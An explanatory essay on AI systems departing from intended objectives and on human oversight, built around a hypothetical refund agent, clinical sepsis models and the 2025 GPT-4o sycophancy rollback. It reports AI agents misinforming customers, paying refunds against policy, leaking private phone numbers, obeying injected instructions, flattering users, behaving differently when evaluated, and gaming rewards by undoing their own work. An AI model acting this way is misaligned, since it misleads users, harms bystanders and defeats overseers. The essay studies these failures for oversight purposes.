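# Why deployed AI systems depart from what their developers and customers intended, and how human oversight is meant to catch it

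## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to depart from its objectives?

An organisation deploys an AI system when it puts the system to real use, for example when a hospital starts to rely on software that flags suspicious scans, or a shop lets a chatbot answer complaints. Developers usually test a system beforehand. But Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, that most of this testing happens in controlled settings and that the same input can produce different outputs from one run to the next. A good test result therefore doesn't show how the system will behave with real people, and sometimes it behaves in ways that neither its developer nor the organisation using it wanted.

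When an AI system departs from its objectives, the results are often mundane. In July 2026 the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap suspended its AI agent, a system that uses tools to take a series of actions rather than only answering questions. The company had emailed a subscriber a new price of $69.50 for 24 rolls. It had meant 48 rolls, which would have been a small rise from $66. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that when the subscriber asked about the price, the agent confirmed it, which nobody had wanted it to do. Researchers want to know what causes such behaviour and how people can notice and stop it in time. Noticing and stopping it is usually called human oversight.

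### The parties and their aims

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system or the model inside it. The customer is the organisation that buys or builds on the system and puts it to use. The user is the person who works with the system directly, and a bystander is someone affected by the system who neither bought it nor uses it. A supervisor is a person assigned to watch the running system and step in when needed. One organisation can hold several of these roles, as when a company builds a chatbot and runs it on its own website.

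The terms for developers and customers vary. The EU's AI Act calls the developer the "provider" and the customer the "deployer" (European Commission, *Article 3*). It also uses the term "affected persons", which includes bystanders. Anthropic calls its business customers "operators". OpenAI, confusingly, calls the businesses that build on its models "developers".

These parties want different things. A developer wants sales and a good reputation. A customer wants the work done cheaply and within its own rules, while the user mostly wants a problem solved, preferably in their own favour. Bystanders want to be left alone. Developers know that these wishes conflict. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding whose instruction applies when OpenAI, the business customer and the user ask for incompatible things. In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's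 account of how it wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith also distinguish Anthropic, operators and users, who can give the model instructions, from third parties, who only have interests that the model should weigh. A ranking of instructions cannot protect people who give none, so bystanders depend on the model's training, or on someone at the developer or the customer having thought of them beforehand.

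### A refund agent

As a hypothetical example, an online retailer buys a customer-service agent from a developer. The agent handles 100,000 conversations a day with shoppers, who are its users. It can read order and delivery records and pay refunds by itself, and about 5,000 of these daily conversations end in a refund. Such products are on the market. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced new customer-service capabilities of this kind on 30 November 2026.

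The objective is the result the retailer wants from the agent, in this case quick and fair answers to complaints, so that shoppers come back, without needless payouts. The policy is a half-page of written rules for what the agent may, must and must not do. The agent may pay a refund only if the order is less than 30 days old, the delivery record shows that the parcel was lost or returned, and the refund is no more than $200. It must pass every other refund request to a human employee.

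An agent can follow every rule in its policy and still fail its objective. It would be useless, for example, if it handed every request to the staff. It can also break a rule while doing roughly what the retailer wanted, as it would by refunding a lost parcel on day 31.

A side effect is an unintended consequence of pursuing a task, one that the stated objective does not cover. Suppose a shopper complains about a missing parcel, and the delivery record shows that a neighbour took it in. The agent gives the shopper the neighbour's name and mobile number, the shopper collects the parcel, and the complaint closes without a refund. The conversation went well by every measure the retailer tracks, but the agent shared a neighbour's personal details, which nobody thought to address in the refund policy. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the same problem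 with a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

### Deviations and who pays for them

A deviation is behaviour that departs from the objective or breaks the policy without anyone intending it. The cause may be a case that the tests missed, an incomplete objective or a series of small faults. The idea predates today's agents. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the word "accident" for a situation in which a designer has an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built and deployed for it produces harmful and unexpected results. They wanted to move the discussion from speculation about superintelligent machines to practical faults, and they treated accidents as a separate class of problem from privacy, security and fairness.

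That definition is narrower than deviation because it requires harm, whereas the refund on day 31 is a deviation even if nobody minds. The definition also measures the system against what one designer had in mind. A commercial agent now often has to satisfy at least two organisations, so a conversation that is fine for one can be a failure for another.

The most obvious loser is the customer that deployed the agent. Suppose the agent starts accepting a shopper's word where the policy requires a delivery record, and so pays 100 refunds a day that it should have passed to staff. At $40 each, that comes to $4,000 a day, or nearly $1.5 million a year, and the shoppers who got the money have no reason to complain. Suja Viswesan, a cybersecurity executive at IBM, has described a real service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own, though the account in Digital Today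 is second-hand. A better-documented case is Moffatt v. Air Canada, which *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could apply for a discounted bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight. This contradicted the airline's policy, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for the wrong information.

Other deviations harm the developer. Suppose the retailer pays a fixed price per conversation, and the agent begins to re-read a shopper's entire order history before each reply. The shopper gets a correct answer and the retailer pays the agreed price, but the developer's computing bill rises above its income. Damage to the developer's reputation may well cost it more, since its next sale will be harder after a well-known retailer has switched off its agent. Askell and Carlsmith mention reputational damage among the reasons why Anthropic does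 not want its models to help in ways that create serious risks.

The neighbour with the parcel is a bystander. She may now get calls from a stranger, and she has no account with the retailer or chat window to object through. This has happened to real people. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) records that in June 2025 a user asked Meta's assistant on WhatsApp for a train company's contact details and received a private individual's phone number. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026) reports that a software developer in Israel started getting customer-service calls because Google's Gemini was giving out his number.

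### Misuse, attack and ordinary error

Money can also leave the retailer wrongly without any deviation. Some shoppers cheat. If one of them sends back an empty box and the delivery record duly shows a return, the agent has kept to its policy, and the loss comes from the shopper's deliberate misuse. (The AI Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is wider. It covers use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, whether or not the person means any harm.)

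Someone is also to blame when an outsider attacks the system. An attacker might hide text in an attachment that instructs the agent to pay out $200, and the agent might obey. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts this under "misaligned goals", together with plain misunderstandings, such as an assistant that deletes all the files after a request to clean up the desktop. Rao and colleagues separate the two in their categories for monitoring deployed systems. They place attacks and misuse under security, and the question of whether the system still works as intended under functionality. It makes sense to keep attacks apart from deviations, because an attacker will look for a new weakness when the retailer fixes the old one, whereas an error such as misreading a delivery record involves no adversary. OpenAI's grouping still has some merit, since the system ends up pursuing the wrong aim either way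 and the entry in the refund log may look identical.

Ordinary error is harder to separate from deviation, because every system that works from statistical patterns makes some mistakes, as human clerks do. The retailer might decide to accept wrong payments in 1% of refunds, or 50 a day, in which case 100 a day would be a deviation. But even 50 wrong payments point to a fault if they all involve the same courier. The retailer may also decide that some behaviour, such as giving out a stranger's phone number, is unacceptable however rarely it happens.

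The retailer has to set its own tolerance, because the AI Act's definitions do not supply the number. The Act defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and the intended purpose as the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The retailer's own refund rules are not part of either definition.

### Human oversight

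Catching a deviation is the supervisor's job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of that job, developed from a 2025 seminar across computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Their oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

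A shopper who notices a wrong refund and reports it is useful, but she is not a supervisor by this definition because nobody assigned her the task. An employee who reads conversations but has no authority to stop payments doesn't qualify either, because she can monitor but not intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight of this sort creates an illusion of control, because it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means. The requirement that oversight reduce harm is the hardest to meet. The retailer would have to show that fewer or smaller wrong payments went out than would have without the employee, not just that she opened 400 conversations on Tuesday, and that comparison is seldom easy to make.

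The supervisor of an AI system can also have another role. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who uses a diagnostic system and overrides its wrong outputs, which makes her both a user and a supervisor. Oversight can also have several layers, from correcting single outputs to checking the system as a whole.

How much a supervisor can prevent depends on their role in the process. A human in the loop approves each action before it takes effect, while a human on the loop watches a system act by itself and can stop it. The terms have a history in the debate about autonomous weapons. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites a 2012 Human Rights Watch definition, under which a human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the terms have become ambiguous, and that people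 now say "in the loop" both of workers who label training data and of managers who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. It proposes asking what would happen without the human. If the system would produce no decision, the human is in the loop and works as a "gate". If the system would carry on, but the human could have changed the outcome, the human is on the loop and works as a "switch".

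With a gate, the refund agent prepares each of the 5,000 daily refunds and an employee releases the payment. At two minutes per refund, this takes about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts, which uses up much of what the retailer hoped to save. With a switch, payments go out by default, and one or two employees watch them on a screen or read the records the next morning. They suspend refunds if something looks wrong. This is far cheaper, but some refunds are paid before anyone checks them.

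The retailer's policy mixes the two, since requests above $200 wait for an employee and smaller ones can go straight through. Baum and Laux describe a similar mixture in a car whose driver has to confirm each lane change and can override the choice of route, but is too slow to interrupt emergency braking. They consider it a design problem when the same person has to act as both gate and switch. Their categories describe only the person's causal position. By their test, an employee who approves every refund without reading the request is still in the loop, because no refund is paid without that approval. Effective oversight also requires that the person in either position have the information, ability and authority to use it.

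## Why do training and testing miss cases that turn up in use?

Developers can't find every fault before release, which leaves some for supervisors to catch. Suppose the refund agent's developer runs 10,000 test conversations, has people check every one, and finds no wrong decision. That result is still consistent with about 30 wrong decisions a day once the agent handles 100,000 real conversations a day. The tests may also have left out whole kinds of request, or the agent may have passed for the wrong reasons.

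### How much a clean test proves

The figure of 30 comes from the rule of three, a standard shortcut in statistics. If the agent fails in a share p of conversations, it passes one test with probability 1 − p and all of n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. By convention, statisticians rule out any p for which that probability is below 5%, so the largest p not ruled out satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, so p is about 3/n.

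After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, or 30 conversations a day. The true rate may be far lower, but these tests can't show that. A limit of 30 a day may be acceptable for wrong payments, but not for more serious failures. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the developer would need 300,000 tests without a failure. A single failure in n tests would raise the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

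Cars would need an impractical amount of test driving. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, advised testing for three to ten times the expected distance between accidents. If a critical accident should happen only once in 100 million miles, the upper figure means a billion miles of test driving, or about 25 round trips on every road in the world.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Testing 10,000 rewordings of the same 50 complaints is closer to running 50 tests, which would allow a failure rate of 6%. Test conversations that employees write in tidy sentences provide little evidence of how the system will handle a shopper who sends a blurred photo and changes her mind halfway through. Rao and colleagues also mention that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them and may then behave differently.

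### Rare cases

Even a perfectly representative test will miss most individually rare situations. Suppose 1,000 different odd situations can arise in the retailer's chats, each once in a million conversations, and the agent mishandles them all. One might be a parcel delivered to a shopper who had died, and another an order that two people paid for jointly before they divorced. Together, the 1,000 situations make up one conversation in 1,000, so the agent mishandles 100 conversations a day.

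A test of 10,000 conversations will contain about ten odd ones, almost certainly all different. If the developer fixes how the agent handles all ten, 990 odd situations remain, and the agent fails 99 times a day instead of 100.

More of them turn up in real use. After 30 days the agent has had three million conversations, and by the same arithmetic, any given situation has a 95% chance of having come up. The retailer could have seen about 950 of the 1,000, but only after the agent had failed shoppers in them. This result depends heavily on how many situations the failures are spread across. If there were 100,000 odd situations, each arising once in 100 million conversations, the agent would fail just as often at first, but a month of use would reveal only about 3% of them.

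Koopman made the same comparison for automated driving, assuming a dangerous surprise every million miles. If there are only 100 kinds of surprise, a billion miles of testing will show each of them about ten times, and with luck engineers can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the same testing will show 1% of them, and fixing those will increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. Statisticians use the term "heavy tail" when there are so many rare events that their combined risk stays large. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) warned that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by test-driving vehicles and fixing the failures that occur.

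Koopman still held this view in 2026. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* argues that after investing tens of billions of dollars, companies have realised that there are too many such cases to catch them all. Many of them involve only familiar things, but the combination changes what the car should do. A car must stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then drive on, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car must wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". Repairs can also fail, and Koopman gives the example of a school district that tried, without success, to help train Waymo's driverless cars to stop for school buses.

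Nobody knows in advance how heavy the tail is for refund requests, and my 1,000 situations are only an illustration.

The retailer can get a rough idea of how many odd situations it hasn't yet seen by checking whether each week's failures repeat earlier ones. If nearly every failure is new, most of those situations have yet to appear.

### Distribution shift

A rare case is one that arises in normal business but that the tests missed. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained or tested on and those that arise in use. During training, a developer adjusts a model until its outputs fit a set of examples, but this does little to determine what the model will do with inputs unlike those examples. Arnold and Toner (2021) warn in *AI Accidents* that even subtle differences can make a system malfunction if they are systematic.

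Suppose the retailer starts selling wardrobes, which arrive in three boxes. The courier marks the order as delivered when the first box arrives. The agent has only dealt with single parcels, so it tells shoppers who have received one box that their order is complete. The agent could make this mistake on every wardrobe order with a missing box, and another 100,000 tests on single parcels would not reveal it.

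A model can also fail in use because a clue it relied on in training is missing. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a skin-cancer model that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks were a good clue in the training images, but they are no help if the model has to assess a spot before a doctor has marked it.

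### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues mainly studied a different problem, called underspecification. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on test cases resembling the training data. Suppose every lost parcel in the retailer's old records has both the status "lost" and an apology from the courier. One version of the agent might rely on the status and another on the apology, and both would get the same score. If the courier then starts apologising for late parcels too, the second version will pay refunds for parcels that are only late.

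The paper illustrates this with a simple model of an epidemic, in which β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data can be used to estimate only that difference. The rate is 0.3 a day both with β = 0.5 and D = 5 and with β = 0.4 and D = 10, so both versions fit the early data equally well. But the share of the population infectious at the same time peaks at about 23% in the first version and about 40% in the second.

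D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image-recognition models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged about 76%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across models. On heavily pixelated images, the average fell to about 20% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. They also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease. The performance of those models varied more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test.

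Distribution shift alone would not explain this, because identically trained models should then all have the same defect. The models date from 2020, and the paper's larger image models did much better on pixelated images, though their performance still varied more on these than on ordinary images. An updated model with the same test score as the old one may therefore still behave differently, so customers need to test it on their own difficult cases.

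### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have run into this problem with a model that predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

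Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model against the records of 27,697 adult patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. With an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 of them, or 67%. It still raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. According to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a patient with an alert had a 12% chance of having sepsis, so staff had to examine eight patients to find one case.

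The Michigan researchers also calculated the AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. They got 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides had defined sepsis differently. If so, more testing with Epic's definition would only have produced Epic's figure again.

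COVID-19 also caused a sudden distribution shift for the model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals got 43% more alerts even though they had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained. The study did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct, since hospitals had cancelled routine operations and the remaining patients were sicker.

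Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it across 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site. However, the score at which it caught 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or get too many alerts. Staff would also have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

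Accuracy can also decline slowly while the software stays the same. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, tracked four clinical AI systems for 18 to 24 months after release, and all four got worse. The AUROC of one sepsis model fell from 0.80 before release to 0.79 in the first six months and 0.75 after that. Its calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, deteriorated sooner. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients' demographics. The study covers one organisation and doesn't name the systems, so it doesn't show how common such declines are. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025), a meta-analysis of studies on brain scans, found that commercial systems' sensitivity was 7.7 percentage points lower in clinical use than in validation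 studies.

### Operating limits, staged release and detectors

A developer can declare operating limits, the conditions under which it expects the system to work. Epic advises hospitals to disregard the second model's scores during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. This limit is clear and easy to check, but it leaves many patients without a reliable prediction. At the four health systems, between 10% and 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and had no blood count, so the hospital has to find them in some other way.

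Software can enforce some limits. Koopman recommends pairing a machine-learning system with a simpler, conventional program that blocks unsafe actions. For the refund agent, such a program could stop any payment above $200. It could not detect that the courier had entered the wrong delivery status. The retailer can also only write limits for problems it has thought of.

Staged release means starting a system with little or no real influence and expanding its use if all goes well. A hospital can first run a model silently, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians, to find weaknesses before anyone relies on it. The Mass General Brigham hospitals did this with Epic's second sepsis model on 198,494 encounters before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC between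 0.85 and 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The overall figure was higher because it included the many patients who went home from the emergency department, who were easier to classify.

Dutta and colleagues found no decline in accuracy, but they observed the model for less than six months, and most of the decline in Kopanitsa's sepsis model came later. A silent run is also less informative for a refund agent, because nobody knows how a shopper would have answered a reply she never saw. The retailer could instead give the agent 1% of its conversations for a month. Those 30,000 conversations would include about 30 of the 1,000 unusual situations. Even if all of them went well, the failure rate at full scale could still be as high as 10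 a day, by the rule of three. A trial in March would also provide little evidence of how the agent would handle the Christmas rush.

The remaining option is to let the system run and have it pass unfamiliar cases to a person. Robotaxi companies already do this with remote assistants, who help when the system has low confidence, for instance about the colour of a traffic light. Koopman considers them essential but warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they were not trained for. An overconfident system won't request help, and even when it does request help, the assistant may need tens of seconds to understand the scene.

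One way to build a detector is to use underspecification by training several models and seeing where they disagree. In the experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, pairs of the 50 image models disagreed on 51% of photos of objects in unusual settings. But they also disagreed on about 25% of ordinary photos of the same kinds of object, so a detector based on disagreement alone would raise many false alarms.

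Even a much better detector would create a lot of unnecessary work for the retailer's staff. Suppose it flags 90% of the 100 odd conversations each day and only 1% of the ordinary ones. The staff would then receive 90 odd conversations and 999 ordinary ones, so only about one in twelve would need their attention. The detector would still miss the other 10 odd conversations each day.

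## How can a system do its task and still cause unwanted side effects?

A detector for unusual requests would probably not flag the conversation in which the refund agent gives a shopper the neighbour's mobile number, because couriers leave parcels with neighbours every day and the agent solves the shopper's problem. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help either, because the agent would pass them.

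An agent can do its task and still cause harm because its objective omits something people care about. The developer may also have trained it on a proxy, a measurable substitute for the real objective, such as shoppers' ratings of answers instead of how useful the answers are. Or somebody's instructions may leave a gap that the agent fills badly.

### What the objective leaves out

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) describes a self-driving car that yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules, but drives through puddles at full speed and soaks people on the pavement. This is the best way to drive if the car's objective is a short travel time. Its developers checked whether it would hit pedestrians, but never considered that it might splash them.

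Developers can easily add puddles to a system's objective once someone has complained about them, but nobody can list every such thing beforehand. In Florida, a robot vacuum cleaner ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, spreading them around the house. Another in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, that problem emerged only after the product reached Asia.

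A system can cause side effects even when its objective is right. In Boston, self-driving cars stopped for seagulls standing in the street. The developers had programmed the cars to avoid obstacles, which is what passengers want, but hadn't included the information that the cars could edge forward until the birds moved. They later added it. Giving less weight to avoiding obstacles instead would have made the cars more dangerous.

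Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties, which the table applies to the neighbour's phone number.

| Property | Possible values | The neighbour's phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | Usually mild, but serious if the shopper is hostile |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Irreversible, since the shopper now has the number |
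| Avoidability | Avoidable or unavoidable | Avoidable, since the shopper only needs to know which door to knock on |
| Frequency | Common or rare | Rare overall, but common among parcels left with neighbours |
| Stochasticity | Certain or only probable under given conditions | Probable, if the agent mentions the number in some replies and not in others |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | Partial, since the agent has its own reply on record but not the calls that follow |
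| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or not | Doesn't prevent it, since the complaint closes |

People are much more likely to notice a side effect if it stops the system from completing its task, a property called exclusivity. A car stuck behind seagulls isn't getting its passengers anywhere, so someone will soon report it. A complaint that closes successfully attracts no attention, and Saisubramanian and colleagues say that side effects that don't block the task are typically hard to identify at the design stage. Even when a system can observe a side effect, it may not recognize it as unwanted. A robot may register the scratch it has made on a wall without having any information that people mind scratches.

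They suspect that many side effects are bad enough to need attention but not to justify withdrawing the product. The developer then has to change the system's behaviour while it stays in use.

### Penalties for side effects

Developers who can't list every side effect can try to discourage change in general. An agent that learns by trial and error maximises a number called the reward, and the developer can subtract a penalty from it:

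adjusted reward = R − λ × d

Here R is the reward for the task, and d measures how much the agent has changed its surroundings compared with some baseline. The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how heavily the change counts.

Suppose the car can take a fast route that earns 10 and does damage measured at 5, or a detour that earns 8 and does no damage. If the damage penalty has weight λ, the fast route is worth 10 − 5λ, so the detour scores higher only when λ exceeds 0.4. At λ = 0.3, the fast route is worth 8.5, so the car still takes it and soaks pedestrians.

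A very high λ causes a different problem if every route does some damage. Suppose the detour has a puddle too and does damage of 1, so it is worth 8 − λ. It beats the fast route once λ exceeds 0.5. But staying in the garage earns 0 and does no damage, so the car won't leave if λ is above 8.

Saisubramanian and colleagues describe an alternative that puts the task first and lets the agent give up a limited amount of reward, called the slack, to reduce side effects. With a slack of 2, the car can take the detour that earns 8 instead of 10, but with a slack of 1 it can't, however much damage the fast route does. They therefore consider this method unsuitable for safety-critical side effects.

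### Two ways to measure change

The car example assumed a damage score of 5, but in practice the developer needs a measure that works for damage nobody has thought of. One idea is to count the states of the world the agent can no longer bring about. A robot that has moved a chair can move it back, but one that has smashed a vase can't make it whole again.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019) turned this into a formula in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*:

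d = (1/N) × Σ max(0, reach(b, x) − reach(s, x))

The sum runs over all N possible states x of the environment. The current state is s and the baseline state is b. The term reach(s, x) is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher the faster the agent can get from s to x, and 0 if it can't get there. The formula replaces negative differences with zero, so it counts only losses in reachability.

Suppose a robot can stand on the left or right of a room with a vase that is either intact or broken, which makes four states. For simplicity, we ignore travel time, so reach is always 1 or 0. From the baseline, with the vase intact, the robot could reach all four states. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only two, so d = (1 + 1)/4 = 0.5. If breaking the vase earns 10 and walking around it earns 8, the robot will walk around the vase only if λ exceeds 4. That threshold is ten times the one in the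 car example with the same rewards, because the damage score is a tenth as large. A value of λ can therefore be interpreted only relative to the scale of the damage measure.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) proposed a related method, attainable utility preservation, in *Conservative agency via attainable utility preservation*. It gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them:

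adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and ∅ means doing nothing. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 6 and 4 if the robot does nothing and 6 and 1 if it breaks the vase. The changes add up to 0 + 3 = 3, and dividing by 6 + 4 = 10 gives a penalty of 0.3λ.

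Because the formula uses absolute differences, it penalises gains as well as losses. It would penalise a robot for the extra power it got by picking up a master key it didn't need, whereas relative reachability would not.

Both methods worked in small simulated worlds made of squares. Attainable utility preservation reduced side effects even when its auxiliary goals were randomly generated, which is surprising because such goals contain no information about what people value. *Avoiding side effects in complex environments*, also from 2020, by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, tested the method in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agents completed their task and avoided many side effects, with a modest loss in performance.

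### Baselines and open-ended agents

A penalty on side effects can itself cause bad behaviour, depending on the baseline used to measure change. With the obvious choice, the state of the world when the agent started, the agent is also penalised for changes it didn't cause, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues illustrated this with a conveyor belt in a sushi restaurant. A diner is about to eat a dish, which can't be undone, so the agent does better by pushing the dish off the belt.

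The developer could instead compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. The agent then leaves the sushi alone, but it gains by undoing its own good work. In another test, the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt that would have carried it over the edge. This baseline gave the agent an incentive to collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Similarly, a refund agent could pay a refund, collect its reward for a satisfied shopper and then cancel the payment.

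Krakovna and colleagues used a third baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. Combined with relative reachability, it avoided both problems in their tests. But this baseline includes any earlier damage, so the agent has no reason to repair damage it has already caused.

None of these baselines distinguishes changes that people want from changes they don't. One proposal in the survey by Saisubramanian and colleagues is to infer preferences from the way people have left a place. If a vase stands intact in a busy hallway, people have presumably taken care to walk around it. But the agent can tell that the vase survived through care rather than chance only if it knows how vases break and how people move.

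Applying these methods outside simulations is even harder. Saisubramanian and colleagues noted in 2020 that relative reachability was difficult to use in anything more complex than a grid world, and that both methods depend on how the agent represents its surroundings. The robot's room has four states, but a refund agent's surroundings include every shopper, courier and neighbour, and nobody can list their possible states or work out which ones a reply makes unreachable. If the agent's records have no entry for a neighbour's peace and quiet, a formula based on those records assigns no penalty for disturbing it. Doing nothing is also not a harmless baseline when a shopper is waiting for an answer.

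The survey also covers methods that rely on people. An agent can treat everything it is unsure about as locked and ask a human before changing it, though in one version it stops working if a side effect turns out to be unavoidable. People can also change the environment to suit the agent. This may be the easiest solution for the retailer, which could delete phone numbers from the delivery records before the agent reads them and would then need no penalty. But this only works for side effects the retailer already knows about.

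### Training on a proxy: GPT-4o

The penalties are designed for cases where R, the reward for the task, is correct. For a chatbot, R is usually slightly wrong. Developers can't directly measure whether an answer was good for the person who asked, so they use proxies. In April 2025, one of these proxies contributed to an embarrassing failure at OpenAI.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, OpenAI rates them using several reward signals, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether a response is correct, helpful, safe and in line with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. OpenAI has to decide how much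 each signal counts.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also like to hear that they are right, so the buttons partly reward agreement. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

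A small increase in the weight given to user feedback can make training favour flattery over honesty. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an honest answer scores 9 on the main signal and 6 on user feedback, and a flattering one scores 8 and 9. If user feedback has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the honest answer gets 9 − 3w and the flattering one gets 8 + w, so the flattering answer wins when w exceeds 25%. Raising the weight from 20% to 30% would therefore change which answer training favours, even with the same users and answers. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

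OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. Its offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new model and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those given the new model seemed to like it. Their reaction was weak evidence, because the A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and a model that has learned to collect thumbs-up will do well on such a test whatever else it has learned.

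Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, but its release process had no test for it. The company relied on its good figures over the testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

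OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) reports that it uncritically praised almost any idea, including harmful ones, and that users, AI experts and former executives were increasingly concerned. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, as a quick remedy. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to The Decoder (2025), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday.

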